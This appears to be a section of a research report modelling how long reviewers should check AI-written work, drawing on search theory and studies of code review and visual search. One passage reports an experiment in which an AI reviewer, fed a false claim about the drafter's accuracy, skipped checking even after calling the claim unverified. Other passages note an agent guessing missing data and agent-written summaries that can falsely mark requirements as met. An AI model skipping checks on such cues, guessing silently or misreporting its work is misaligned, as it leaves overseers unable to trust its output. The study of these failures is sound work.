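As the error rate falls from 30% to 1%, the share of briefs that go out with a flaw does not change. The reviewer stops when another minute of checking is no longer worth the time, and the chance that a flaw remains at that point depends on the search time and the costs, not on how good the AI is. A better AI gets the reviewer to that point sooner, so the improvement only saves time. Each tenfold drop in the error rate removes 11.5 minutes of checking. Fewer flaws escape only once the AI is so good that the reviewer doesn't check at all, and to justify that, somebody would have to audit about 350 briefs and find every one correct.

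So a manager who sees checking times fall after an upgrade can't conclude that the reviewers have become complacent. At an error rate of 1%, even an ideal reviewer spends about 50 seconds on each brief and misses 85% of the flawed ones. The manager would have to know the error rate, the search time and the stakes to tell an ideal reviewer from a careless one.

To reduce escapes while the AI still needs checking, an organisation has to lower the break-even rate. One way is to make flaws quicker to find, for example by linking every figure to the line it came from. If that halves the mean search time to 2.5 minutes, the escape rate halves to 0.42%, and the best check at a 10% error rate shortens from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. But at a 1% error rate the best check lengthens from 0.8 minutes to 2.1, because faster searching makes it worth spending more time on outputs that were barely worth checking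 before.

The constant escape rate is an untested prediction that depends on the exponential detection curve and on committing to a time in advance.

### What changes when the search works differently

Many reviewers send an output back as soon as they find one serious problem. Iida (1984), in *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process*, analysed searches that end this way. The reviewer still compares the chance of a remaining flaw with q†, but now updates that chance after every minute of finding nothing. For a brief with a 10% error rate, the longest worthwhile check rises slightly to 12.8 minutes, while the average falls to 12.0 because some checks end early. The escape rate is no longer constant and rises slightly as the AI improves. Lijo calculates that flaws escape in 0.60% of outputs at an error rate of 30%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.84% at 2%.

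Iida also allows the target to be in one of several places, with a different reward for finding it in each. The best search starts where a given amount of effort is most likely to find the target, and continues longest where the reward is largest. Someone checking a contract would start with mistakes that are common and quick to spot, and finish with those that would do the most damage.

Some searches can be completed, such as comparing every figure in a brief with the filings. Suppose this takes ten minutes and always exposes any wrong figure. Every minute is then equally productive, so if the first is worthwhile, so is the last. The reviewer should check everything if the error rate is above 10/590, or 1.7%, and nothing if it is below. A better AI can therefore make the finished work worse. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, a sensible reviewer goes from checking every figure to checking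 none, and the escape rate rises from zero to 1.5%.

This matters for the two analysts who stopped after the first two companies' figures matched. Suppose that a brief has a 10% chance of containing one wrong figure, and that the error is equally likely to belong to any of the three companies. After two companies match, the chance that the third company's figures are wrong rises from 3.3% to 3.6%, even though the chance that the brief contains an error falls from 10% to 3.6%. So if checking the first company was worthwhile, checking the third is slightly more so. Stopping early makes sense only if errors cluster, so that a brief with correct figures for two companies is probably correct throughout.

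A code reviewer often has to understand a change before they can see anything wrong with it. Awasthi and Chaudhary describe an S-shaped curve, proposed by Ohba for software testing, that starts slowly in this way. With this curve and the same five-minute mean, the reviewer should not check at all below an error rate of 1.4%, and just above it should check for about four and a half minutes. The simple rule can mislead here, because at error rates between 1.4% and about 2.8% the first minute of checking is not worth the time even though the whole check is.

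Reviewers may be unable to find some flaws by the method they use, such as an omission that rereading won't reveal. Bartolucci and Vivo allow for a share of such flaws. If a fifth of flaws are of this kind, the escape rate is 0.85% plus a fifth of the error rate, or 2.85% when the AI gets 10% of briefs wrong and 1.45% when it gets 3% wrong. In this case a better AI does reduce escapes, because it produces fewer of the flaws that reviewers can't catch.

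The exponential curve does not suit every search, and *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) extended Koopman's solution to other shapes. With the two other curves that Lijo tried, the escape rate no longer stayed constant as the AI improved. Anyone who has measured a detection curve for their own reviewers can skip the formula and directly compare the total cost of a few checking times.

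### What it costs to trust the AI too much

So far the reviewer has known the error rate. Suppose instead that they believe it is *m* times lower than it is. They stop κ·ln m minutes too early, and flaws escape at *m* times the break-even rate. Each extra escape costs c − R, so the additional damage comes to κ(m − 1) minutes per output. Subtracting the time saved leaves a net loss of

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

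The next table applies this to briefs with a true error rate of 10%. The last column gives the average loss per brief compared with a reviewer who knows the true rate.

| Believed error rate | Checking time | Escape rate | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 min | 8.5% | 33.5 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 4.2% | 12.0 min |
| 5% | 8.9 min | 1.7% | 1.5 min |
| 10% (correct) | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 0 |
| 20% | 15.8 min | 0.42% | 1.0 min |
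| 50% | 20.4 min | 0.17% | 4.0 min |

Reviewers don't need a precise estimate of the error rate, because being wrong by a factor of two in either direction hardly matters. For larger mistakes, underestimating is much worse than overestimating. A reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of five loses 12 minutes per brief, while one who overestimates it by the same factor loses four. With a factor of ten, the losses are 33.5 minutes and seven. Overestimating wastes only checking time, which grows with the logarithm of the mistake, whereas the damage from underestimating grows in proportion to the mistake, up to a limit. For these briefs the limit is 41.7 minutes, the loss from not checking at all.

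The two mistakes also look different to a manager. The over-trusting reviewer who believes the error rate is 1% finishes each brief about 12 minutes sooner, counting both checking and repairs, and looks more productive to anyone who measures only time, while the suspicious reviewer looks slow. The losses from over-trust appear later, often in another department.

Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a reviewer who trusts the AI more never has reason to check for longer, and so lets through at least as many flaws. The exponential curve affects only the size of the loss. The formula takes the reviewer's belief about the AI as given, so how people form such beliefs is a separate question.

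### When the reviewer pays only part of the cost

A reviewer with perfectly accurate beliefs may still check too little. The 600 minutes it takes to undo a wrong figure may fall mostly on colleagues or clients, and a self-interested reviewer counts only their own share. Suppose that share is 60 minutes, perhaps an awkward meeting and some rework. The reviewer's break-even rate is then 5/(60 − 10) = 10%, so they do not check a brief with a 10% error rate. The organisation loses 41.7 minutes per brief compared with the best check, as much as it would lose if the reviewer trusted the AI completely.

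Even a reviewer who bears half the loss from a missed flaw checks for 8.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and twice as many flaws escape. A reviewer whose share of the loss is 15 minutes or less has no selfish reason to check even a brief that is certain to be wrong, because finding the flaw takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten. This can easily happen when the person who finds a problem also has to fix it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if employers try to solve this by basing pay only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers checking grows without limit as the AI improves.

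Reviewers who check little because the stakes are low can look the same as reviewers who trust the AI too much. Lijo discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen because the language model GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 30.9 minutes. The consultants with GPT-4 may have thought it was better at the task than it was. Or they may have judged its accuracy well enough but seen little point in careful checking, since nobody outside the experiment would act on a wrong answer. Lijo notes that the published data can't separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by varying the stakes or by telling some participants how often the model is wrong.

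Showing reviewers the AI's true error rate helps those who over-trust it, but not those who already know the rate and don't suffer the consequences of missed errors.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested parts of this theory on an AI reviewer, because an experimenter can tell a model any error rate and count every check it makes. The task was to review a brief with three figures for each of three companies, taken from quarterly reports filed after the models' training data had been collected. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, wrote the drafts, and Lijo changed one figure in some of them. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, so nine lookups covered the whole brief. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking the whole brief therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worth the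 time if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error.

In a first experiment, Lijo fixed the number of lookups. The reviewer caught none of the altered figures with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The first lookup was the most productive, partly because the reviewer picked the altered line about twice as often as expected by chance.

Lijo then told the reviewer the true error rate and let it choose how much to check. It checked more when the rate was higher, but in 96% of 120 reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, just above the break-even point, it checked every line in 54% of them, and from 10% upwards it always did. The average number of lookups rose with the logarithm of the error rate, roughly as the theory predicts, but no single review followed the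 formula. Looking only at the averages would give the false impression that the reviewer adjusted its effort gradually.

All-or-nothing checking is best when every lookup is equally useful, but here the first lookup was more useful than the rest. At a 5% error rate, stopping after one lookup would have saved about four minutes per draft compared with either checking everything or checking nothing. In many of the reviews at a 2% error rate, the reviewer wrote out a comparison of those two options and seems not to have considered anything in between.

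To test over-trust, Lijo gave the reviewer drafts with a 30% error rate but told it the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, whereas it made at least one lookup in all 40 when told the true rate. The share of briefs sent out with a wrong figure rose from 0% to 22.5%. By the time values in the instructions, the false belief saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of damage. The reviewer's arithmetic was correct, since checking at a 3% error rate takes more time than it saves.

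The reviewer corrected the brief whenever it opened a line that exposed the wrong figure, so all the damage came from lookups it did not make. Lijo also added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this instruction, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Across all 40, 17.5% of the briefs still went out wrong.

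The experiment provides no direct evidence about people. The model's instructions stated its costs, whereas human reviewers are rarely told what a missed error costs, and they get tired and bored. Lijo also tested only one reviewer model on one kind of task, with flaws that may have been easier to find than natural ones. The results are more relevant to organisations that use one AI to check another. There, a reassuring sentence about the drafting model's record could eliminate most of the checking, and a general warning may not restore it.

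There is some evidence that people also weigh the effort of checking an AI against what is at stake. Lijo cites experiments in which Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found this. It is still unclear whether people gradually check more as the risk rises or switch between extremes, as the AI reviewer did.

### When small differences in skill change how people work

A person can also do the task without the AI, an option that Lijo's checking formula leaves out. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses what share of tasks to give to the AI and how carefully to check the results. The worker gains from success, loses from failure and dislikes effort. If they detect an error, they redo the task themselves. Workers differ in how efficiently they do the task and how well they check, and each ends up doing everything by hand, delegating everything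 without checking, or delegating everything and checking it.

A worker's total gain from delegation is the gain per task multiplied by the share of tasks delegated, so workers delegate every task if the gain per task is positive and none if it is negative. A tiny change in skill can turn that gain from negative to positive and so change how the worker does every task.

In Huang and colleagues' illustration, the worker succeeds 75% of the time alone and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. A fairly efficient worker, at 0.75 on their scale, does everything by hand if their checking ability is just under 0.25. If it is just over 0.25, they delegate everything and check it, but they catch only about 22% of the AI's errors, so their success rate drops from 75% to 71%. The effort saved makes up for the extra failures for the worker, but the institution is worse off because it has more at stake in each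 task and counts only part of the saved effort as a benefit. A slight improvement in checking skill therefore leads to worse work, even though the worker acts rationally and knows exactly how good the AI is.

Huang and colleagues describe the transitions among all three ways of working as sharp. In their main model, however, workers who already delegate everything increase their checking effort continuously from zero as their checking ability rises, much as checking time increases in Lijo's formula just above the break-even rate. The increase can still be steep. For a worker with an efficiency of 0.5, the best effort is zero at a checking ability of 0.18, 15% of the maximum at 0.20 and 49% at 0.30. Two colleagues with similar skills could therefore both be right to check very different amounts, given their own stakes.

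Huang and colleagues find a true jump between unchecked and checked delegation when they change how checking works so that either the first bit of effort finds almost nothing or getting started takes a lot of effort. A light check is then never worthwhile, so a worker whose skill increases slightly goes from no checking to a substantial amount. The slow-starting code review also jumps, from no checking to four and a half minutes. This suggests that sudden lapses in checking are most likely where reviewers need a long time to understand an output before they can judge it.

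The option of working by hand also changes the effect of a better AI. In Lijo's basic model, a better AI leaves the escape rate unchanged until checking stops, but in Huang and colleagues' model it can make results worse. Suppose an efficient worker who is poor at checking does everything by hand, with 75% success, when the AI's success rate is 65%. If the AI's rate rises to 70%, the worker finds it worthwhile to delegate everything unchecked, and the success rate of the work falls from 75% to 70%.

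Huang and colleagues show how to estimate their model's parameters using data from one clinician who read chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician's diagnoses fully matched the experts' in 17 of 38 cases without AI and 15 with it, while the AI alone matched them in 14. From these numbers, the researchers infer that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors, and the model implies that this person should work unaided. But the estimate of checking ability depends on a difference of one case, and they had excluded cases in which the clinician appeared to overrule a correct AI. They present the exercise as an illustration of the method, not as a test of whether people switch abruptly.

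## Allowing for deadlines and output length

The best amount of time to spend checking a one-page financial brief with a 10% error rate was 12.3 minutes, assuming the reviewer could keep checking for as long as it was useful. But most reviewers have a meeting to get to, a colleague waiting or other outputs to check. They also receive outputs of very different lengths, and may spend little more time on a ten-page report than on a one-page brief.

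### What a time limit costs

Suppose a manager allows five minutes per brief. If the mean search time is also five minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of the flaws, and 3.7% of briefs go out wrong instead of 0.85%. The limit saves 7.3 minutes of checking per brief, but the extra missed flaws add 16.7 minutes of later work, for a net loss of 9.4 minutes. When the reviewer has to stop, another minute of checking would still save 4.3 minutes of later work.

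A time limit also changes what happens when the AI improves. A reviewer with enough time lets through flaws in 0.85% of briefs, whether the AI gets 30% or 1% of them wrong. With a five-minute limit, the reviewer finds 63% of flaws whenever the AI's error rate is above 2.3%, so escapes fall in proportion to the AI's errors. They are 11% of briefs when the error rate is 30%, 3.7% when it is 10% and 1.1% when it is 3%. Below 2.3%, the limit no longer matters because the reviewer would stop within five minutes anyway. If escapes fall with every upgrade, reviewers may therefore be short of time, although flaws they can't find at all produce a similar pattern.

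In this kind of search, a deadline only cuts the check short. A reviewer who knows from the start they have five minutes has no reason to stop after four. For a reviewer who weighs clues, a deadline also changes how much evidence to require before deciding.

### Why the best bounds fall as a deadline nears

In the report with 200 citations, 5% of citations are wrong if the report is sound and 30% if it is flawed. Suppose the reviewer has time to open only one more, and that approving a flawed report is as bad as rejecting a sound one. Opening the citation is useful only if the result could change the decision. A wrong citation multiplies the odds of a flaw by six, and a correct one multiplies them by 0.74. Approval is therefore still better after a wrong citation if the reviewer initially thinks the chance of a flaw is below 14.3%, and rejection is still better after a correct one if that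 initial estimate is above 57.6%.

The upper limit is 95.5% with time to check ten more citations and 64.8% with time for only two. A reviewer who is 70% sure that a report is flawed should therefore keep checking when ten checks remain, but reject it at once when only two remain. These limits ignore the time it takes to open a citation, and including it would narrow the range further. At the deadline, the reviewer chooses whichever answer is more likely.

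Frazier and Yu (2007), in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, proved a general version of this. In their model, observations arrive one at a time, each takes time, and missing the deadline carries a separate penalty. The best policy is to keep observing while the probability of a flaw lies inside an interval that never widens and eventually closes. As the deadline nears, another observation still takes time and may carry a greater risk of missing the deadline, so a degree of doubt that doesn't justify another observation now won't justify one later. The result also covers uncertain deadlines, such as a possible interruption, as long as the risk of being cut off in the next moment doesn't fall over time.

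The proof requires that missing the deadline be at least half as bad as making a wrong decision, so that it is no better on average than guessing by coin flip. Otherwise the reviewer may do better to let the deadline pass, and the interval can widen. This may happen with an approval request that lapses into a refusal, if little is lost when the agent has to ask again, but it usually doesn't with a report due at a board meeting.

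Decisions made just before a deadline are the least reliable, even when the reviewer does everything right. A reviewer who rejects a report because it has a 58% chance of being flawed will be wrong in 42% of such cases.

### Why bounds can fall without a deadline

*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) studies someone who chooses between two options with no deadline and a constant cost of time, but doesn't know how much better one is than the other. The best bounds again fall towards zero, eventually in proportion to 1/t. If the evidence still favours neither option after a long time, the two are probably close in value, so more evidence will settle the choice only slowly and a wrong choice will do little harm.

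Only the point about slow evidence carries over to reviewing, because a flaw that is hard to see can be as damaging as an obvious one. Suppose, in the search model, that half of all flaws take an average of five minutes to find and the other half take 50. At first, the reviewer finds a remaining flaw at a rate that implies a mean search time of nine minutes. After ten minutes without finding a flaw, any flaw still there has an 86% chance of being a hard one, because most of the easy ones would have turned up. The mean search time implied by the current rate has then risen to 22 minutes, and the break-even error rate has risen from 1.5% to 3.7%. With an error rate of 10%, the reviewer should stop after about 12 minutes, much as before, but will then have missed a flaw in 4.4% of briefs.

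Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki also prove that when the bounds fall, slower decisions are less accurate. A manager reading review logs may therefore find that flaws escape more often from long reviews than from short ones. The long reviews were long because the cases were hard, and cutting them short would have made them worse, so the pattern doesn't show that the extra time was wasted. If someone other than the reviewer sets the stopping time, more time does improve accuracy.

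We also can't tell from the logs why bounds fall. Fudenberg and colleagues show that any pattern of bounds is optimal for some assumed cost of time. A reviewer who lowers their standards after 20 minutes may be responding sensibly to a hard case, or may find reviewing more tedious as time passes.

### Time pressure when the AI answers first

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested how time pressure affects people's use of AI advice. Participants played doctors who used a set of logical rules to treat sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a passable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for the recommended maximum of 60 seconds per patient. The table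 gives the results without and with the timers. A passable medicine earned half a point, and "followed poor advice" counts agreement with both passable and wrong recommendations.

| Condition | Average score | Seconds per patient | Followed poor advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI advice shown first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then AI advice | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

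The timers clearly made people more likely to follow poor advice when they saw it first. A drift-diffusion model could explain this, although Swaroop and colleagues did not fit one. In the earlier example, a reviewer who started halfway to approval approved 35.6% of flawed outputs. Suppose that hurry brings both bounds 30% closer while the reviewer's initial trust stays the same. The reviewer now starts most of the way to approval and approves 65% of flawed outputs. The share of sound outputs they reject stays close to 3.2%, so the extra errors are wrong approvals.

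If this is right, people in a hurry should stick with whichever answer they had first, even if it was their own. Work by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop and colleagues discuss, fits that prediction. When people had less time to reconsider their own answer after seeing the AI's, they usually relied on the AI less.

Following the AI was also a reasonable way to save time here. People without AI lost 15 points when they were timed, but those who saw AI advice first lost only three. The participants were solving unfamiliar puzzles with all the information on the screen, and their mistakes didn't harm any patients. A clinician or programmer who knows the material may behave differently.

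In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. After a timed shift, they kept up much of the faster pace when the timers were gone. If an organisation rushes its reviewers for a week, they might keep rushing afterwards, but a 20-minute experiment is weak evidence for that.

More recent research covers AI agents but relies on self-reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they supervise coding agents. How closely they checked depended partly on time pressure, along with trust, the importance of the task and the consequences of an action. The study did not measure how many flaws they missed as a result.

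### Dividing time over a queue

A reviewer with a fixed amount of time for a queue has to decide how to divide it. Suppose the reviewer has 100 minutes for 20 briefs. Ten are routine, with an error rate of 5%, and ten are risky, with an error rate of 20%. The search time and the costs are the same for every brief.

The reviewer should divide the time so that the last minute on each brief prevents the same amount of damage. Otherwise, moving a minute from one brief to another would prevent more. When missed flaws do equal damage and search times are equal, this means leaving every brief with the same chance of an undetected flaw, the rule that Lijo takes from Koopman's search theory. Setting 0.20·exp(−V₁/5) equal to 0.05·exp(−V₂/5) shows that the risky brief should get 5·ln 4, or 6.9, more minutes than the routine one. Since each pair of briefs has ten minutes, the risky one gets 8.5 and the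 routine one 1.5.

| Way of dividing 100 minutes | Risky briefs | Routine briefs | Expected escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last minute worth the same | 8.5 min each | 1.5 min each | 0.74 |
| Equal time | 5 min each | 5 min each | 0.92 |
| Full check until time runs out | 15.8 min for the first four | 8.9 min for the first four | 1.52 |

Without any checking, 2.5 flawed briefs would get through on average. Giving every brief equal time loses the organisation about 110 minutes more than the best division, which is more than the total time spent reviewing. Checking each brief in full, in order of arrival, loses about 460 minutes more. The reviewer in the last row gives each brief the time that would be best if no others were waiting, and runs out of time with 11 briefs untouched and one barely started.

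Dividing time unequally helps only if the reviewer can tell which briefs are risky; otherwise, equal time is best. A reviewer who labeled every brief wrongly would let 1.56 flawed briefs through, so one who fully trusts the labels needs to get roughly 78% of them right to do better than with equal time.

Outputs also differ in how much harm a flaw would do and how long it takes to find, and both affect the value of another minute of checking. In this queue, the last minute spent on every brief saves 4.3 minutes. If a brief has a 10% chance of an omission that takes 50 minutes on average to find, the first minute of checking it saves only 1.2 minutes. That brief would be worth checking if the reviewer had nothing else to do, but in a busy queue it gets no time.

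### When the output is longer but the time is not

Now suppose the brief grows from one page to two, and each page has a 10% chance of containing a flaw. The chance of at least one flaw is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the reviewer has no clue where to look, doubling the material doubles the mean search time to ten minutes. With the same five minutes of checking, the escape rate is 19% × exp(−0.5), or 11.5%. That is three times the rate for the one-page brief, and higher than the 10% that would escape if nobody checked the one-page brief.

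| Brief | Error rate | Mean search time | Checking time | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page | 10% | 5 min | 5 min | 3.7% |
| Two pages | 19% | 10 min | 5 min | 11.5% |
| Two pages | 19% | 10 min | 10 min | 7.0% |
| Two pages | 19% | 10 min | 24.2 min (best) | 1.7% |
| Four pages | 34% | 20 min | 5 min | 26.8% |

Longer outputs do harm only when checking time doesn't grow with them, as when a manager sets a daily target for the number of reviews regardless of their length. The best check for two pages takes almost exactly twice as long as the best check for one and leaves the same risk per page.

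The calculation assumes that an output has at most one flaw that matters. Allowing a separate flaw on each page changes the result little. The escape rate is 11.8% if the reviewer fixes each flaw and carries on, or 11.3% if one discovery sends the whole brief back. The order of reading matters more. A reviewer who fixes each flaw they find but spends all five minutes on the first page lets 13.3% through.

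It also assumes that nothing guides the search, which is often too pessimistic. Headings or a well-organised diff let a reviewer skip material that can't do much harm. If linking every figure in the two-page brief to its source brings the mean search time back to five minutes, the escape rate after five minutes of review falls from 11.5% to 7.0%. Automated tests lower the error rate instead. If they catch half of the flaws on each page before the review begins, the escape rate is 5.9%. With both links and tests, it is 3.6%, about the same as for the short brief, provided the flaws the tests miss are no harder to find than the ones they catch.

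Added length makes some flaws harder to find than the calculation implies. A reviewer can spot a contradiction only by comparing two passages, and doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of pairs. If this raises the mean search time to 20 minutes, 14.8% of the two-page briefs escape detection.

### What happens to large code changes

Software teams record the size of each change and what reviewers did with it, so code review offers the best evidence on whether longer outputs get more attention. *DeputyDev* (2025), a company's trial of an AI review assistant, found almost no correlation between the number of changed lines and review time (0.095, 0.004 and 0.052 in its three groups). This would be consistent with reviewers spending about the same time on every change, but recorded review times may include hours of waiting, which would hide a difference of a few minutes in reading.

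Comments are another sign of reviewers' attention. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 182 open-source projects. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files lower the odds by about 60%. A file without comments wasn't necessarily neglected, since a reviewer may read it and find nothing to say, and large changes often include many trivial edits.

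A file's position in the list also affects how carefully it is reviewed. Review tools usually show files in alphabetical order, and reviewers tend to start at the top. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last, and spent much less time on the later files. They divided their time in the way that was most wasteful in the queue example, leaving the last items whatever time remained.

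In the project histories, the effect of position was tiny. The share of files with a suspected missed bug rose from 56.7% for the first file to 61.5% for the thirtieth. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change it contained a bug fix for that file, identified by words such as "fix" or "error". A measure that flags more than half of all files is too crude to reveal much about reviewers. Pull requests with two or three files had as high a rate as those with more than 20, while those with exactly ten files had a rate of only 35.1%. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes may lack context. The low rate at ten files could also come from the kind of work that produces changes of that size.

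For AI-written code, the most detailed record comes from one software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 of the company's pull requests. By April 2026, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, while the median change had grown from 35 lines to 61. To read everything without working longer hours, reviewers would have had to spend about 70% less time on each line.

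The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with automated AI review rose from 19% to 84%. The share of all pull requests with a human reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting. It looks as if reviewers did a fixed number of careful reviews while the number of pull requests grew. Whether this was a good use of careful reviews depends on which changes received them, and the published totals don't show that.

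The share of changes that engineers at the company later reversed declined slightly, and bug fixes did not become more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that such measures miss many defects. The automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the flaws may not have surfaced yet. After adjusting for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show that anybody spent longer reading them.

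Reviewers can also turn down a large change. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises two analyses of agent-written pull requests in which larger changes were less likely to be merged. In one of them, this was true for every agent covered. Reviewers abandoned many of the rejected pull requests. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a split between changes that people merge almost instantly and changes that go through repeated rounds of review and fail. An open-source maintainer can ignore a 2,000-line change from a stranger's agent more easily than an employee can ignore one from a colleague. None of these studies measured how the share of flaws that reviewers found in AI-written code varied with the size of the change, so the steep rise in missed flaws in the two-page example remains a prediction.

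### Shortening what the reviewer reads

Summarising a long output reduces the reading but not the number of places where something could have gone wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and leaves a trace, a long record of its steps with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

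In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and checked its work using the ordinary trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find a child's ticket price and guessed it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. Many found the trace wordy and repetitive, and several had doubts about what the agent was doing but decided not to investigate.

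The second study compared three kinds of summary, with the full trace still available. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked its statements to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list also took the longest to review, averaging nearly nine minutes per task, compared with six and a half for the others. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the difference may reflect how hard the errors were to spot.

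For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list into the trace, so that clicking a requirement opened the relevant step and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old one, half of them wrong, and a timer turned red after five minutes. When participants found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, which the researchers did not consider a meaningful gain.

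The reported averages imply that even this small gain came entirely from participants rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new interface. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, a miss rate of 46%. With the new one, their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

More time might not have helped much. Participants took just under four minutes per answer on average, and most stopped before the time limit. Many checked the parts where mistakes were easy to recognise, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. The researchers had also written the new interface's notes by hand from the agent's account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick beside that requirement.

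## Allowing for trust in the AI and the reviewer's confidence

The calculations so far have mostly taken the reviewer's view of the AI as given. That view consists of two beliefs. The first is the believed error rate, which the reviewer holds before opening the output and which determines how long a check seems worthwhile. The second is confidence in this particular output, which grows as the reviewer searches without finding anything. The reviewer stops checking once that confidence is high enough.

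A reviewer can get either belief wrong, and both mistakes can lead them to stop checking too early. Suppose one reviewer thinks the AI gets only 2% of financial briefs wrong and stops after 4.3 minutes instead of 12.3. Another knows that the rate is 10% but takes a polished summary as a sign that the brief is sound, although flawed briefs have polished summaries just as often as sound ones. This reviewer divides the odds of a flaw by five, estimates the chance of a flaw at 2.2%, and stops after 4.7 minutes. Each mistake loses the organisation ten to twelve minutes per brief. Telling both reviewers the AI's true error rate would help only the first.

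### Missing a larger share of rare targets

When AI improves, reviewers see fewer flaws, and visual search experiments suggest that they will miss a larger share of those that remain. Wolfe and colleagues first studied this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training does not prevent the effect, which studies cited in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also found in radiologists and airport security officers.

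Rare targets might have been harder to see in some of these experiments. Goodhew and Edwards (2024), in *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, ruled this out by using the same 16 pictures of partly hidden guns in both conditions. Their 380 participants looked for a gun among everyday objects and got no feedback. They missed 5.4% of these guns when half of the pictures contained one, and 13.9% when only 4% did. They also gave up sooner when guns were rare, deciding that a picture had no gun in it after 1.8 seconds rather than 2.3. People who persisted longer showed a smaller effect.

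Some of the drop in checking is sensible. According to the checking formula, a reviewer who faces fewer flaws should check less, and the share of all outputs that get through with a flaw should stay constant. Wolfe's participants cut back much less than that. They missed a target in 3.5% of all bags when targets were common and in only 0.3% when targets were rare. If 3.5% had been their break-even rate, they should not have searched at all when only 1% of bags contained a target. The comparison is rough, because nobody had told them how much time a miss would lose them, and some of the misses were probably failures to recognise the target. A rising miss rate becomes a problem when a missed flaw does so much damage that even rare flaws justify a full search.

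### Stopping too soon or failing to notice

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that they stop searching sooner and never look at some of the places where a target could be. Another is that they look at the target but want more evidence before reporting it. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes the second explanation in terms of evidence accumulation, with the evidence about each item starting closer to the "distractor" bound when targets are rare.

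Only the first account predicts that making people look for longer would help much. If they stop before reaching the target, a longer search gives them a chance to find it, but more time to search the rest of the display won't change their decision if they have already looked at the target and dismissed it.

An eye-tracking study by Peltier and Becker seemed to favour the first account. When targets appeared in 10% of displays, people had never looked at the target in 76% of misses. In the rest, they had looked at it but not reported it. Yet attempts to lengthen the search have mostly disappointed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased the detection of rare targets: bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback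 on their answers. It also led to more false alarms.

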